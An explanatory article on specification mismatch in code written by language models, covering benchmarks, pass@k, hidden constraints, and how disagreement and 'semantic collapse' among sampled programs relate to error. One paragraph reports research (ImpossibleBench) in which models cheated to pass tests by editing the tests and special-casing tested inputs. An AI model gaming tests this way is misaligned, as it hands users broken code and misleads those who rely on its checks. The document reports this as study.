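# Specification mismatch in code written by language models

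## From a request to a checked program

Large language models predict how a piece of text continues, and because source code is text, they can write software. A person types a request in ordinary English, perhaps with a few examples, and the model returns a function, a file or, when it works as an agent that can run commands, changes across a whole project. Specification mismatch occurs when the code passes whatever check someone applies to it but doesn't do what the person meant, either because the model misread the task or because nobody wrote down a constraint that mattered. The underlying problem predates AI. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI makes it more serious by producing code faster than people can review it.

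### How a language model writes code

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole keyword such as `return` or a fragment of a variable name. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) describes program generation as ending when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit on time or length. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures give less likely tokens more of a chance, so the same request can yield different programs.

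The task description (the text, with any examples and function signature, that the model receives) is only the start of the text that this loop extends. Suppose it asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers, and the text now ends in `return`. The next tokens might spell out `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, a common Python idiom that keeps one copy of each value, or they might begin something different. The probability of each possible next token depends only on the text so far and the model's numerical weights. An agent that opens project files or runs tests adds the results to the same text. A wish the requester left unstated can affect the outcome only indirectly, through what people who wrote similar requests usually wanted.

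The weights come from training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains the main stage, pretraining. The model predicts the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the true next token more likely. For Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gathered 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They pointed out that a model trained this way produces code as similar as possible to its training data, whether or not that code helps the user.

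That data is repetitive. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) fitted a simple language model, which predicts each token from the few before it, to ten Java projects and to English prose. They measured how unpredictable each token was on average, in bits. The figure fell to a little under 8 bits for English, equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, and in some cases to below 2 bits for Java, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four. For example, a programmer can complete a line that begins `for(i=0;i<10`. A model fitted to one project also predicted that project's code better than it predicted any other project's, because each project has its own vocabulary and patterns.

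Current models are far more capable, but each model's programs still tend to be alike. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, drew 50 solutions from each of 24 models for each of 1,000 programming-contest problems. They scored each collection on a scale from 1, when all programs are alike, to the number of programs in the collection. Human solutions averaged 14.27, while the most varied model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 4.84. Jangra and Muresan also picked two distinct human approaches to each problem, and the models tended to use whichever was more popular among human programmers (a correlation of 0.695). When they repeatedly asked one model, Gemma 4 31B, for a solution unlike its earlier ones, variety rose to about 70 percent of the human level, so the model could produce many of the less common programs but rarely did so unasked. Of the 24 models, 22 were open-weight, some of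 them years old, and the other two came from Google's Flash line, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared twelve models on 224 problems and also found that programs from a single model closely resemble one another, more than programs from different models do.

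The causes of this are partly conjectural. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) offers three hypotheses: developers train their models on overlapping collections of code, the models have similar architectures, and contest problems have few valid solutions. The last can't fully explain it, because the human solutions to contest problems varied much more. Memorisation also plays some part, since code models most readily reproduce frequent and simple snippets, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025). Training after pretraining may narrow the output further. Developers now commonly reward models for programs that run correctly, and Jangra and Muresan note that rewarding correctness alone often concentrates the output on repeated implementations.

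A language model's tendency to write familiar code can change what a program does as well as how it looks. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked a Google model for a program that finds the largest number you can form from a list of digits. The model returned code that finds the largest digit in the list, which is a far more familiar exercise.

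### The wish, the description, the reference solution and the check

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which can be read in two ways. For the list `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, one person expects `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, with a single copy of each value, while another wants every repeated value removed and expects `[1, 3, 4]`.

Suppose the requester is the second person. The intended behaviour is then to drop the 2 altogether and to meet every other requirement this person would insist on if asked. The task description is the sentence about removing duplicates. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026), a description d admits a set of feasible readings, I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, one of which is the intended program P*. If the readings differ in behaviour, the text alone does not identify P*.

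A reference solution is a program that people have accepted as correct and compare other programs against. It is only one way to write the program. After filtering, the collection of contest problems that Jangra and Muresan used had an average of 176 correct C++ submissions per problem. The check is the procedure that decides whether to accept a new program. It may use the description, the reference solution, both or neither, but it cannot compare the program with what the requester had in mind unless it includes asking them.

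In ordinary work, the person who wants a program describes it and can be asked what they meant, but there is usually no reference solution. Each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) comes with a description, a reference solution and tests, but there is nobody to ask. Researchers therefore have to use the reference solution and tests as a proxy for the intended behaviour.

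The remaining vocabulary is easiest to show on the same function, again for the requester who wants repeated values gone.

| Term | Meaning | Example for `remove_duplicates(numbers)` |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A program that people accept as correct and compare others with | `return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]` |
| Unit test | An automatic comparison of the function's output with the expected one | `assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]` |
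| Stated test | A test that the model sees | The line above, pasted into the task description |
| Hidden test | A test that the evaluator keeps back to judge the result | `assert remove_duplicates([7, 7]) == []` |
| Type | The kind of value that a variable may hold or a function may return | `numbers: list[int]`, a list of integers |
| Type checker | A tool that looks for clashes between types without running the code | It reports an error at the call `remove_duplicates(5)` |
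| Precondition | What must hold of the inputs before the function runs | `len(numbers) > 0` |
| Postcondition | What must hold of the result afterwards | `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` |

A precondition is a requirement the caller must meet. The precondition in the table excludes empty lists, so a function that crashes on one still meets its specification. A postcondition is a requirement the function must meet for every input that satisfies the precondition, whereas a unit test checks a single input.

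### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

Research on generated code often uses two small benchmarks from 2021. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, consists of 164 Python tasks. Each has a function signature, a short description, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The team wrote the tasks by hand because public repositories, and therefore the training data, already contained solutions to many existing problems.

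MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues at Google, is a set of 974 beginner-level programming tasks written by crowdworkers. Each task has a description of about one sentence, a reference solution and three tests. In the original experiments, the prompt included all three tests, and the same tests were used to evaluate the model's code.

HumanEval and MBPP are now historical benchmarks, and their short, self-contained functions are very different from the projects coding agents work on. Later studies reuse them because they already include descriptions, solutions and tests. Richter and Papadakis used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have larger test suites. Biagiola and colleagues used translations into TypeScript, a language with a type checker. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) altered reference solutions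 from both benchmarks to create pairs of programs for comparison. MBPP task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed kinds of data. Richter and Papadakis point out that the description does not define what counts as the maximum. Only the tests make clear that the task's writer wanted the largest integer rather than, say, the largest number of any kind. Some of the benchmarks' tests are weak, which is covered in the discussion of tests as checks on intent.

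The usual score on such benchmarks is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs per problem (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 0.3, while pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

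A model's score depends heavily on k. In 2021, the largest Codex model scored 28.8 percent on HumanEval at k = 1 and 72.3 percent at k = 100. Benefiting from the higher rate requires running a hundred programs against the tests and keeping one that passes, which a user without tests cannot do. Austin and colleagues reported that their largest model solved close to 60 percent of MBPP problems with at least one of 80 samples, though only about one sample in six succeeded.

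### Kinds of check

Pass@k relies on tests, which are only one of five common kinds of check. The five kinds differ in what someone has to supply.

A similarity score measures how closely a new program matches a reference solution, without needing to run either one. Software compares the two as text or as syntax trees (branching outlines of a program's grammatical structure), or passes both to a neural network trained to compare code.

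Type checking needs a language with types and, in many cases, annotations such as the `list[int]` in the table. The checker usually examines a finished program. Biagiola and colleagues also study a variant called constrained decoding, which runs the checker while the program is being generated. The checker rejects a proposed token if no continuation could turn the text into a well-typed program, and the software then tries another.

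Tests need inputs and a way to tell whether the output is right, usually an expected value for each input. Programming-contest sites check submissions this way and keep their tests hidden. Developers can also leave postconditions in the finished software as runtime checks. Lahiri distinguishes these from tests because they apply to every execution in actual use, not just to inputs chosen beforehand.

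A reviewing model is a second language model, or the same one given different instructions, that reads the task description and the code and returns a verdict or a score. It needs little other input. Dristi and Dwyer call such methods instruction-based, to distinguish them from measures that execute the code and those that compare it with a reference solution.

Proof requires the most preparation. A person or a model writes a precondition and a postcondition in a formal language, and a program verifier tries to prove that every input satisfying the precondition leads to a result satisfying the postcondition. In the standard notation, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Programmers can write P, C and Q together in languages built for the purpose, such as Dafny, whose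 verifier checks the logic without running the program.

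## What counts as specification mismatch

A check accepts some programs and rejects others, and the programs it accepts can still behave differently from one another. A little notation helps to pick out the mismatches among them. As before, I(d) is the set of readings that a description d permits, and P* is the program the requester wants. Let A be the set of programs that the check accepts, and D the set of inputs for which the requester cares about the result. A program P is a specification mismatch if

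1. P belongs to A,
2. P(x) ≠ P*(x) for at least one x in D, and
3. the difference arose because the model misread d, or because d left out a constraint.

P* stands for a behaviour, since many differently written programs compute the same results. Richter and Papadakis call two programs semantically indistinguishable on a set of test inputs T if they give the same output for every input in T. If the check is a set of tests, a mismatch is a program that gives the same outputs as P* on T but a different output for some other input in D. If the requester also cares about side effects, such as whether the function alters the list it receives, P(x) must include them too.

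A program must pass the check to count as a specification mismatch, so the same program can be a mismatch under a weak check and an ordinary failure under a stronger one.

### Unintended readings and contradicted descriptions

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines the programs that failed when GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder were given 2,268 Python and Java exercises. One exercise asked for a function to check whether two words "have the same characters". The model's code counted how often each character occurs, so it accepted only anagrams. The benchmark's author meant that the same characters should appear in both words, regardless of how often, so `aab` and `ab` would match. Both readings are ordinary, but the code implements the unintended one, so P is in I(d) but isn't P*.

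Another exercise asks for the number of vowels in a word and states that "y" counts as a vowel only at the end. The model's code broke this rule. This is a contradicted description, where P falls outside I(d) altogether. Chen, Yu and colleagues attributed the error to the position of the sentence about "y" in the prompt. The Google model made the same kind of error when Austin and colleagues asked for the largest number that could be formed from the digits and it returned the largest digit.

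The two cases need different remedies. Carefully comparing the code with the description can, in principle, reveal a contradiction between them. It can't reveal that the code follows an unintended reading, because the code and the text agree, so someone has to supply more information.

A description can have several readings for different reasons. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) borrow their categories from requirements engineering, the study of how to state what software should do. A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, incomplete if it doesn't define the response to some class of inputs or situations that can occur, and contradictory if some of its statements conflict. Their examples use MBPP task 14, which asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When they left out the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that took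 the area of the base as an input. When they replaced the prism with a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", it wrote one that computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching.

Code can mismatch even a vague description, as that last program does. The phrase is obscure, but it mentions a distance, so code that doesn't use one contradicts it. If a description contradicts itself, no program satisfies all of it, and I(d), taken strictly, is empty. Richter and Papadakis avoid this problem by counting each way of resolving the conflict as a reading.

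### MBPP task 294

The maximum of a heterogeneous list, one that mixes types of data, is a convenient example because the whole disagreement fits in two lines of code. Under the benchmark's tests, the right answer is the largest integer, but when Richter and Papadakis gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the code it wrote returned the largest number of any kind in trial after trial. These two functions reproduce the behaviours in the simplest way:

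```python
def max_integer(values):
    return max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, int))

def max_number(values):
    return max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, (int, float)))
```

The expression `isinstance(v, int)` is true if `v` is an integer, and `float` is Python's type for numbers with a decimal point.

| Input | `max_integer` | `max_number` |
|---|---|---|
| `['a', 3, 5]` | 5 | 5 |
| `['a', 7, 2.5]` | 7 | 7 |
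| `['a', 3, 4.5]` | 3 | 4.5 |
| `['a', 4.5]` | error | 4.5 |
| `['a', 0, True]` | True | True |

The functions agree on every list of words and whole numbers, so tests that use only such lists can't tell them apart. They also agree when a list contains decimals but its largest number is an integer. They differ only when the largest number is a decimal, or when the list has no integers and `max_integer` has nothing to compare. The description permits both functions, so the model's code is an unintended reading. The description also permits a third possibility that Richter and Papadakis mention, the string that comes last in alphabetical order.

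The last row of the table is harder to classify. In Python, `True` and `False` belong to a subtype of `int`, and `True` equals 1, so `isinstance(True, int)` is true and the filter lets `True` through. Someone whose list mixes yes/no answers with measurements would presumably expect 0 from `['a', 0, True]`, but both functions return `True`. If the reference solution uses this filter, the model's code can match it exactly and still be wrong for this person, and comparing the two programs won't reveal the error. If we call this a mismatch, we are also saying that the reference solution isn't P*. The fix is short (`isinstance(v, int) and not isinstance(v, bool)`), but a programmer would write it only after thinking about truth values.

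### Slips, invented names and exploited tests

Plenty of wrong code comes from ordinary coding slips rather than from misreading the request. In one exercise that Chen, Yu and colleagues examined, the model had to check whether a string starts and ends with the same character, but it wrote a search pattern that compares the second character with the last. A rough way to tell a slip from a misreading is to ask whether the code would be a good answer to some other sensible request. Code that finds the largest digit in a list passes this test because people do want that, but hardly anyone wants to compare a string's second character with its last.

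This test sometimes gives a different answer from the published labels. Chen, Yu and colleagues list a standard-deviation function under incorrect mathematical knowledge because it divides by n, the number of data points, while the benchmark's solution divides by n − 1. The standard formula divides by n when the data cover a whole population and usually by n − 1 when they are a sample. The exercise asked only for "the standard deviation", so the model's code looks much more like an unintended reading of the task than a gap in mathematical knowledge.

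Models also call library functions that don't exist. This isn't specification mismatch, because the mistake is about the library, not the request. It usually shows up as soon as the line runs. A call to a missing function does count as mismatch if the function exists in the newest version of the library but not in the version the requester has installed, because the code then breaks a constraint that the description left out.

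Deliberately exploiting tests is also different from specification mismatch. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the task descriptions, told models to prioritise the descriptions, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, when a single expected value was changed in each. Models cheated by methods that included editing the tests and returning special results for the tested inputs. In those tasks, the description gave the intended behaviour and the code violated it to pass the tests, whereas a mismatch can arise when the tests are valid and the code passes them without cheating. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, also distinguish the failures they study from deliberate test exploitation.

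### Kinds of hidden constraint

Haing and colleagues studied those failures by taking 49 tasks from HumanEval+, removing constraints from clear descriptions and turning each removed constraint into a hidden test. Hidden constraints in general fall into four kinds, according to what they specify.

| Kind | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Which kinds of value the function may receive or should count | Whether 4.5 or `True` counts in MBPP task 294 |
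| Input range or relation | Which inputs of the right type can occur, and how they relate to each other | Whether the list can be empty, or two lists can differ in length |
| Form of output | The order, precision or container of a result whose content is right | Whether a list of unique elements must be in ascending order |
| Usage | How other code will call the function and use what it returns | Whether the caller may modify the returned list |

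Even a one-sentence exercise can leave many constraints on its inputs unstated. An MBPP task in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) asks for the maximum difference between available pairs in a list of tuples (small fixed groups of values). Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, misunderstood "available pairs". The answer to the first of ten yes/no questions clarified that the difference is between values within one tuple, not across all of them. The other questions included whether an empty list should give 0, whether to ignore a tuple with a single value, whether all the values are numeric, and whether the function should handle negative numbers. The task description doesn't explicitly answer any of these.

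Output order is a typical constraint of form. Haing and colleagues describe one task as returning the unique elements in a list, but a hidden test requires them in ascending order. The stated test uses the list `[-2,4,4,6,6]`, which is already in order, so it doesn't reveal this requirement. Every program from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 that passed the stated test failed the hidden one. Another task, described as finding the prime factors of an integer, has the same hidden requirement, and every program from both models met it. The usual method divides out small factors first, so it produces them in ascending order. Whether a hidden constraint causes failures therefore depends partly on how programmers normally solve the task.

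Usage constraints are the easiest to overlook when reading a function by itself. In a Java exercise from Chen, Yu and colleagues, the model's code used a library call to create an unmodifiable list, then tried to sort it. Because both steps were in the same function, running it exposed the error. If the function had returned the list for its caller to sort, each piece could have looked correct alone.

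Some constraints fit under two headings. One requester would say that a list with no integers never occurs, which limits the input range. Another would want the function to return `None` for such a list, which specifies the output.

### When the code is wrong, and when the request is

Code that follows an unintended reading of a specification can still be wrong, even though the text permits that reading. It is wrong if the requester had a definite intention, the code violates it, and a careful reader could have recovered it from the text, the context or common convention. In that case, the model had the information it needed to write the intended program but wrote a different one.

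People often have no definite intention about unusual inputs. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, turns them into proposed tests, and lets the user answer yes, no or "Undef" to each. An input on which the requester has no view is excluded from D, so a program's behavior on that input can't make it a mismatch. Answers can also conflict. In the exercise about tuples, one answer limits the comparison to values within the same tuple, but a later one allows the program to flatten all the tuples into a single list, which would remove the information about which values belonged together.

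Whoever wrote MBPP task 294 may never have considered decimals. Richter and Papadakis take the tests as evidence that the author wanted integers only, but filtering with `isinstance(i, int)` is a common way to remove strings. One of w3resource's *Python* exercises uses it to find the maximum and minimum of a heterogeneous list. Tutorialspoint's *Find Min-Max in heterogeneous list in Python* is about finding the minimum and maximum "number", but its code keeps only integers, and its example list contains only words and whole numbers. Nothing connects either page with the MBPP task's author, but they show how someone could write an integer filter without thinking about decimals. If that happened here, the author had no intention about `['a', 3, 4.5]`, and the model's answer of 4.5 is wrong only by the benchmark's rules.

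Other intentions are definite but impossible to recover. One *DevIntent* description specifies a sorted copy of a list of non-negative integers. The full requirement is ascending order if the first and last elements have an odd sum, and descending order if the sum is even. That sum is odd in the stated test, so plain ascending order passes, and no reader could guess the rest. All five sampled programs failed the hidden test, but this shows very little about the model's grasp of intent.

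The description in another *DevIntent* task specifies a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. To pass the hidden test, however, the function must reverse any string with no letters, so that `'1234'` becomes `'4321'`. Richter and Papadakis assume that P* is always one of the readings in I(d), but here a program could pass only by doing something the description arguably rules out.

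Convention can fill some gaps, though it doesn't always support the benchmark's reading. In everyday usage 4.5 is a value and is larger than 3, which supports the model's reading of task 294. Most people would also say that `True` is not a number, which counts against both functions. Conventions differ for the standard deviation. Python's `statistics.stdev` divides by n − 1, while NumPy, a widely used numerical library, divides by n by default.

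The remaining premise is that the code violates the intention. Benchmark studies judge this by the reference solution and tests, which can be faulty. EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+, dropped some MBPP tasks because their original tests were wrong. Haing and colleagues found problems in 11 of their own 49 tasks during validation, including stated tests that no program could be expected to pass without knowledge of a hidden constraint. They corrected these, but they acknowledge that a single annotator's judgement defines "intent" throughout. Competent reference solutions can also disagree. The solution to another of w3resource's *Python* exercises finds the maximum of a heterogeneous list by ranking integers above everything else, without discarding the rest. On `[2.5, 1.5]` it returns 2.5, while the solution that filters out non-integers stops with an error. A benchmark that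 used either as its reference solution could fail programs that behave like the other.

The model is at fault when its code contradicts a clear description. It is also at fault when the description leaves a gap that context or a settled convention would have filled. The request is at fault when the code fits the description and nothing else pointed to P*. This is still a mismatch, because the requester has the wrong program, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood anything.

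Researchers don't always distinguish an underspecified request from one that the model misread. To test whether the wording had caused an error, Chen, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to rephrase the description without changing its meaning, then generated the code again. In the exercise about two words, "the same characters" became "the same set of unique characters", and the new code was right. But the new phrase excludes the anagram reading, which the old one allowed, so the rephrasing added information. The experiment therefore shows that the request was underspecified but doesn't show that the model had misread it.

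By this standard, the fault in MBPP task 294 lies mostly with the request, since nothing in "maximum value" excludes 4.5. Some of the fault is the model's if it had the chance to ask "Do decimals count?", which would have been enough to clarify the request. Larbi and colleagues point out that human developers typically ask for clarification when a requirement is unclear.

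## How models fill the gaps in a request

A program does one definite thing, so code written for an unclear request implements one reading of it. When a model writes several programs for the same request, they disagree more, on average, if the request is unclear. But for a large share of individual unclear tasks, every program follows the same reading, and often it isn't the one the requester had in mind. In those cases, comparing the programs doesn't reveal that the request was unclear. Many researchers have expected that it would, because they assumed the model would write some programs for each reading.

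### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

Lahiri's example of an unclear request, removing duplicates from a list, also appears in Orchid, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Yang, Hu and colleagues built Orchid from existing tasks and describe it in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026). Their version of the request adds that the function must preserve the order of the remaining elements, but it could still mean either keeping one copy of each value or dropping every value that repeats. Programs for the two readings return the same result on any list without repeats. The tests come from HumanEval task 26, which requires dropping every value that repeats.

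Programmers usually take "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy, and for a model the phrase can outweigh a clear instruction. The original HumanEval description asks for a function that removes all elements that occur more than once, but the function is named `remove_duplicates`. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that an early 2024 version of GPT-4 kept one copy. When they renamed the function `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, the model wrote the right code. Haing and colleagues included the same task in *DevIntent* with the neutral name `solution`, and all ten programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 removed every copy of the repeated values. Those models are also newer, so the name may not fully explain the difference.

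The wording and examples in a request can affect how a model interprets it, as names can. Chen, Yu and colleagues attributed 56 percent of the mistakes they analysed to misleading wording in the description, 21 percent to poor or insufficient examples and 4 percent to misleading function names. They tested each explanation by changing the suspected cause and generating the code again. As with "the same characters", a reworded description may contain new information, so the 56 percent probably includes requests that were incomplete rather than misleading.

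### Disagreement as a warning

Software can compare several programs by running them on the same inputs and grouping those whose outputs match. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic clustering and list several uses for it. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, picks its answers from the largest groups. ClarifyGPT asks the user a question if it finds more than one group. Other methods treat differing outputs as a sign that some of the code is wrong.

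How much disagreement can reveal about error is the subject of a proof by Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs that a model writes independently for the same description, X a random input of the kind the program will meet in use, and f* the function that gives the correct output. Then

error = Pr(Π₁(X) ≠ f*(X))

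incoherence = Pr(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

and incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

Measuring incoherence requires only the model's own programs, not the reference solution needed to measure error. Two programs that are both right about an input must agree on it, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. The chance that they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong.

Incoherence therefore sets a minimum for the error but no maximum. Suppose a model keeps one copy of each value in 90 percent of its programs and drops repeated values entirely in the other 10 percent, and every input contains a repeat. The incoherence, which is the probability that two of its programs disagree, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With the same incoherence, the error is 0.1 if the requester wants one copy and 0.9 if the requester wants repeated values gone. If the model always keeps one copy, the incoherence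 is 0, but every program is wrong for a requester who wants repeated values gone.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They drew ten programs for each task in HumanEval and a hand-checked part of MBPP, then ran them on about 1,000 generated inputs per task. On average, the programs disagreed on at least one input in 69 percent of the MBPP tasks that had errors and 66 percent of those in HumanEval. The mean error was lower on tasks without any disagreement, but it was still 19 percent for MBPP, compared with 30 percent over all tasks, and 5 percent for HumanEval, compared with 11 percent.

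More samples expose more errors, with diminishing returns. Of the MBPP tasks on which GPT-4o made errors, two programs revealed 40 percent, ten revealed 72 percent and fifty revealed 81 percent. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 similarly increased the figure from 54 to 81 percent. Incoherence also ranked the 16 models in almost the same order as pass@1, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. That makes it useful for comparing models, which is easier than deciding whether to trust a particular program.

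Valentin and colleagues' claim that their method never raises a false alarm depends on their assumption that each description has a single correct function, defined on every input tested. If the requester doesn't care what happens to an empty list, two programs can treat it differently and both be acceptable. The same is true if the request allows any of several answers, such as any pair of numbers that add up to ten. Disagreement between programs also doesn't show whether the description was unclear or the model made an ordinary mistake.

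### Unclear descriptions written on purpose

The task descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP are fairly clear. To study unclear ones, Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each description. Five researchers judged 85 percent of the rewrites natural and found the intended flaw in 93 percent, and the team corrected the failures by hand. The code that models wrote from these versions still had to pass the original tests.

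GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 73.8 percent to 45.1 percent when the task descriptions were incomplete, 34.8 percent when they were ambiguous and 6.7 percent when they were contradictory. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, started higher, at 86.0 percent, and fell to 61.1, 56.1 and 8.5 percent respectively. GPT-4's programs ran without an error on at least 95 percent of the tasks in every version, so a user who only ran the code would have had almost no warning that it was wrong.

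Some rewrites, however, leave out so much that they describe a different task. In MBPP task 6, the program must check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. The incomplete version requires only a check of whether they differ. The contradictory version of task 10 requires the n smallest items in a dataset but also requires returning only one item. A program that returns one item fails the tests, even though it follows part of the text. The fall in pass rates therefore partly reflects how much information the rewriting removed, not just how well the models read.

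Orchid's rewrites were meant to be milder, keeping the original behaviour as a plausible reading. Yang and colleagues gave each of 1,304 tasks four ambiguous versions, using a word with several meanings, unclear grammar, a phrase open to interpretation or a missing detail. People checked the versions of 328 tasks individually. The team then generated five programs per description with models released between March 2023 and January 2025 and compared the programs' test results in pairs. On the HumanEval tasks, the share of pairs with different results rose from 6.8 percent for the original descriptions to 17.5 percent for the ambiguous ones with DeepSeek-V3, and from 14.1 to 28.3 percent with GPT-4.

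These figures confirm that ambiguity increases disagreement on average, but more than 70 percent of GPT-4's pairs still had the same results. The comparison used passes and failures rather than outputs, so it would have missed some differences between programs that failed the same tests.

Orchid also reports a more dramatic result that is harder to accept. On 164 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that relies heavily on software libraries, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 29 to 30 points for all four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 points. Because GPT-4's drop was so large and nearly the same for every kind of ambiguity, it looks more like a problem with the set-up than a weakness in handling unclear text.

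Asking a model whether a description is unclear didn't reliably help either. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 flagged almost every ambiguous description but also almost every clear one. Larbi and colleagues tested how well seven models could tell clear descriptions from unclear ones. None scored above 0.47 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes.

### Semantic collapse

Average disagreement can rise even if many tasks show none. In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis reported how common such tasks are. They consider the set of different behaviours a model produces when sampled repeatedly with the same description. Semantic collapse occurs when this set contains only one behaviour although the description permits several readings. The collapse is benign if that behaviour matches the intended program P*, and detrimental otherwise. A user can't tell which has happened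 without a reference solution or reliable tests.

Their procedure for detecting collapse works through the samples one at a time:

1. Draw a program from the model and keep it for comparison.
2. Draw another program and run both on a set of test inputs.
3. If any output differs, stop, because the model has produced more than one behaviour.
4. If all the outputs match, go back to step 2, until the total reaches k programs.
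5. If all k programs match, record a collapse.

Two samples may be enough for a task that produces disagreement, but a collapsed task always needs k. Richter and Papadakis count a collapse as detrimental if none of the k programs passes the benchmark's tests.

The choice of k depends on how rare a different behaviour one wants to rule out. If the model produces one with probability ε, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To bring this chance down to δ, one needs

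k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ε = δ = 0.05, the ratio is about 58.4, so k = 59. After 59 matching programs, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the model would write something different less than 5 percent of the time. The study's default of ten samples rules out only behaviours with a probability above about 26 percent. Getting down to 1 percent takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost more than $391 for the 378 tasks in MBPP+ with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

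The formula does not include P*, so a large k makes the model's output more predictable without showing whether the requester wanted it.

The experiments used three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of 0.8. With the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected 10 to 16 percent of MBPP+ tasks, depending on the model, at least 3 percent of HumanEval+ tasks, and 18 to 32 percent of 182 recent contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Richter and Papadakis then used unclear rewrites of MBPP+ by Larbi and colleagues. The rate on these rose to between 23 and 55 percent, or 1.45 to 5.53 times the original rate. The rate on unclear versions of HumanEval+ was 1.07 to 3.67 times the original. It hardly changed on LiveCodeBench, at 0.92 to 1.00 times the original.

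The results for GPT-4.1-mini show how little agreement can mean. The last column divides the third by the second.

| Unclear descriptions | All ten programs agree (% of tasks) | All agree and none is correct (% of tasks) | The same with the original descriptions (% of tasks) | Share of agreeing sets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 11.1 | 46% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 11.1 | 58% |
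| MBPP+, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 11.1 | 87% |
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 60% |

When GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten matching programs for an incomplete MBPP+ description, they were more likely to be wrong than right. On HumanEval+, whose descriptions include examples, matching programs were right about six times out of seven. A user with a single request wouldn't know which situation applied. A tool that asks a question only when samples disagree would return wrong code without asking whenever all ten programs matched but were wrong.

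Sampling more programs didn't reliably produce the intended one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 25 programs for each incomplete MBPP+ description, and at least one passed the tests on only 47.6 percent of tasks, 37.6 percentage points lower than with the original descriptions. On many of the other tasks, a user would have had no correct program to choose.

Ten programs that one model writes from the same request share any preference the model learned in training, so they aren't independent evidence of what the requester meant. If most people who write "remove duplicates" want to keep one copy of each value, ten programs that do so are probably right for a typical requester, but all ten are wrong for someone who wants every value that repeats removed entirely. Richter and Papadakis leave open what causes the collapse, but models' general tendency to write familiar code would be enough to produce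 it in a case like this.

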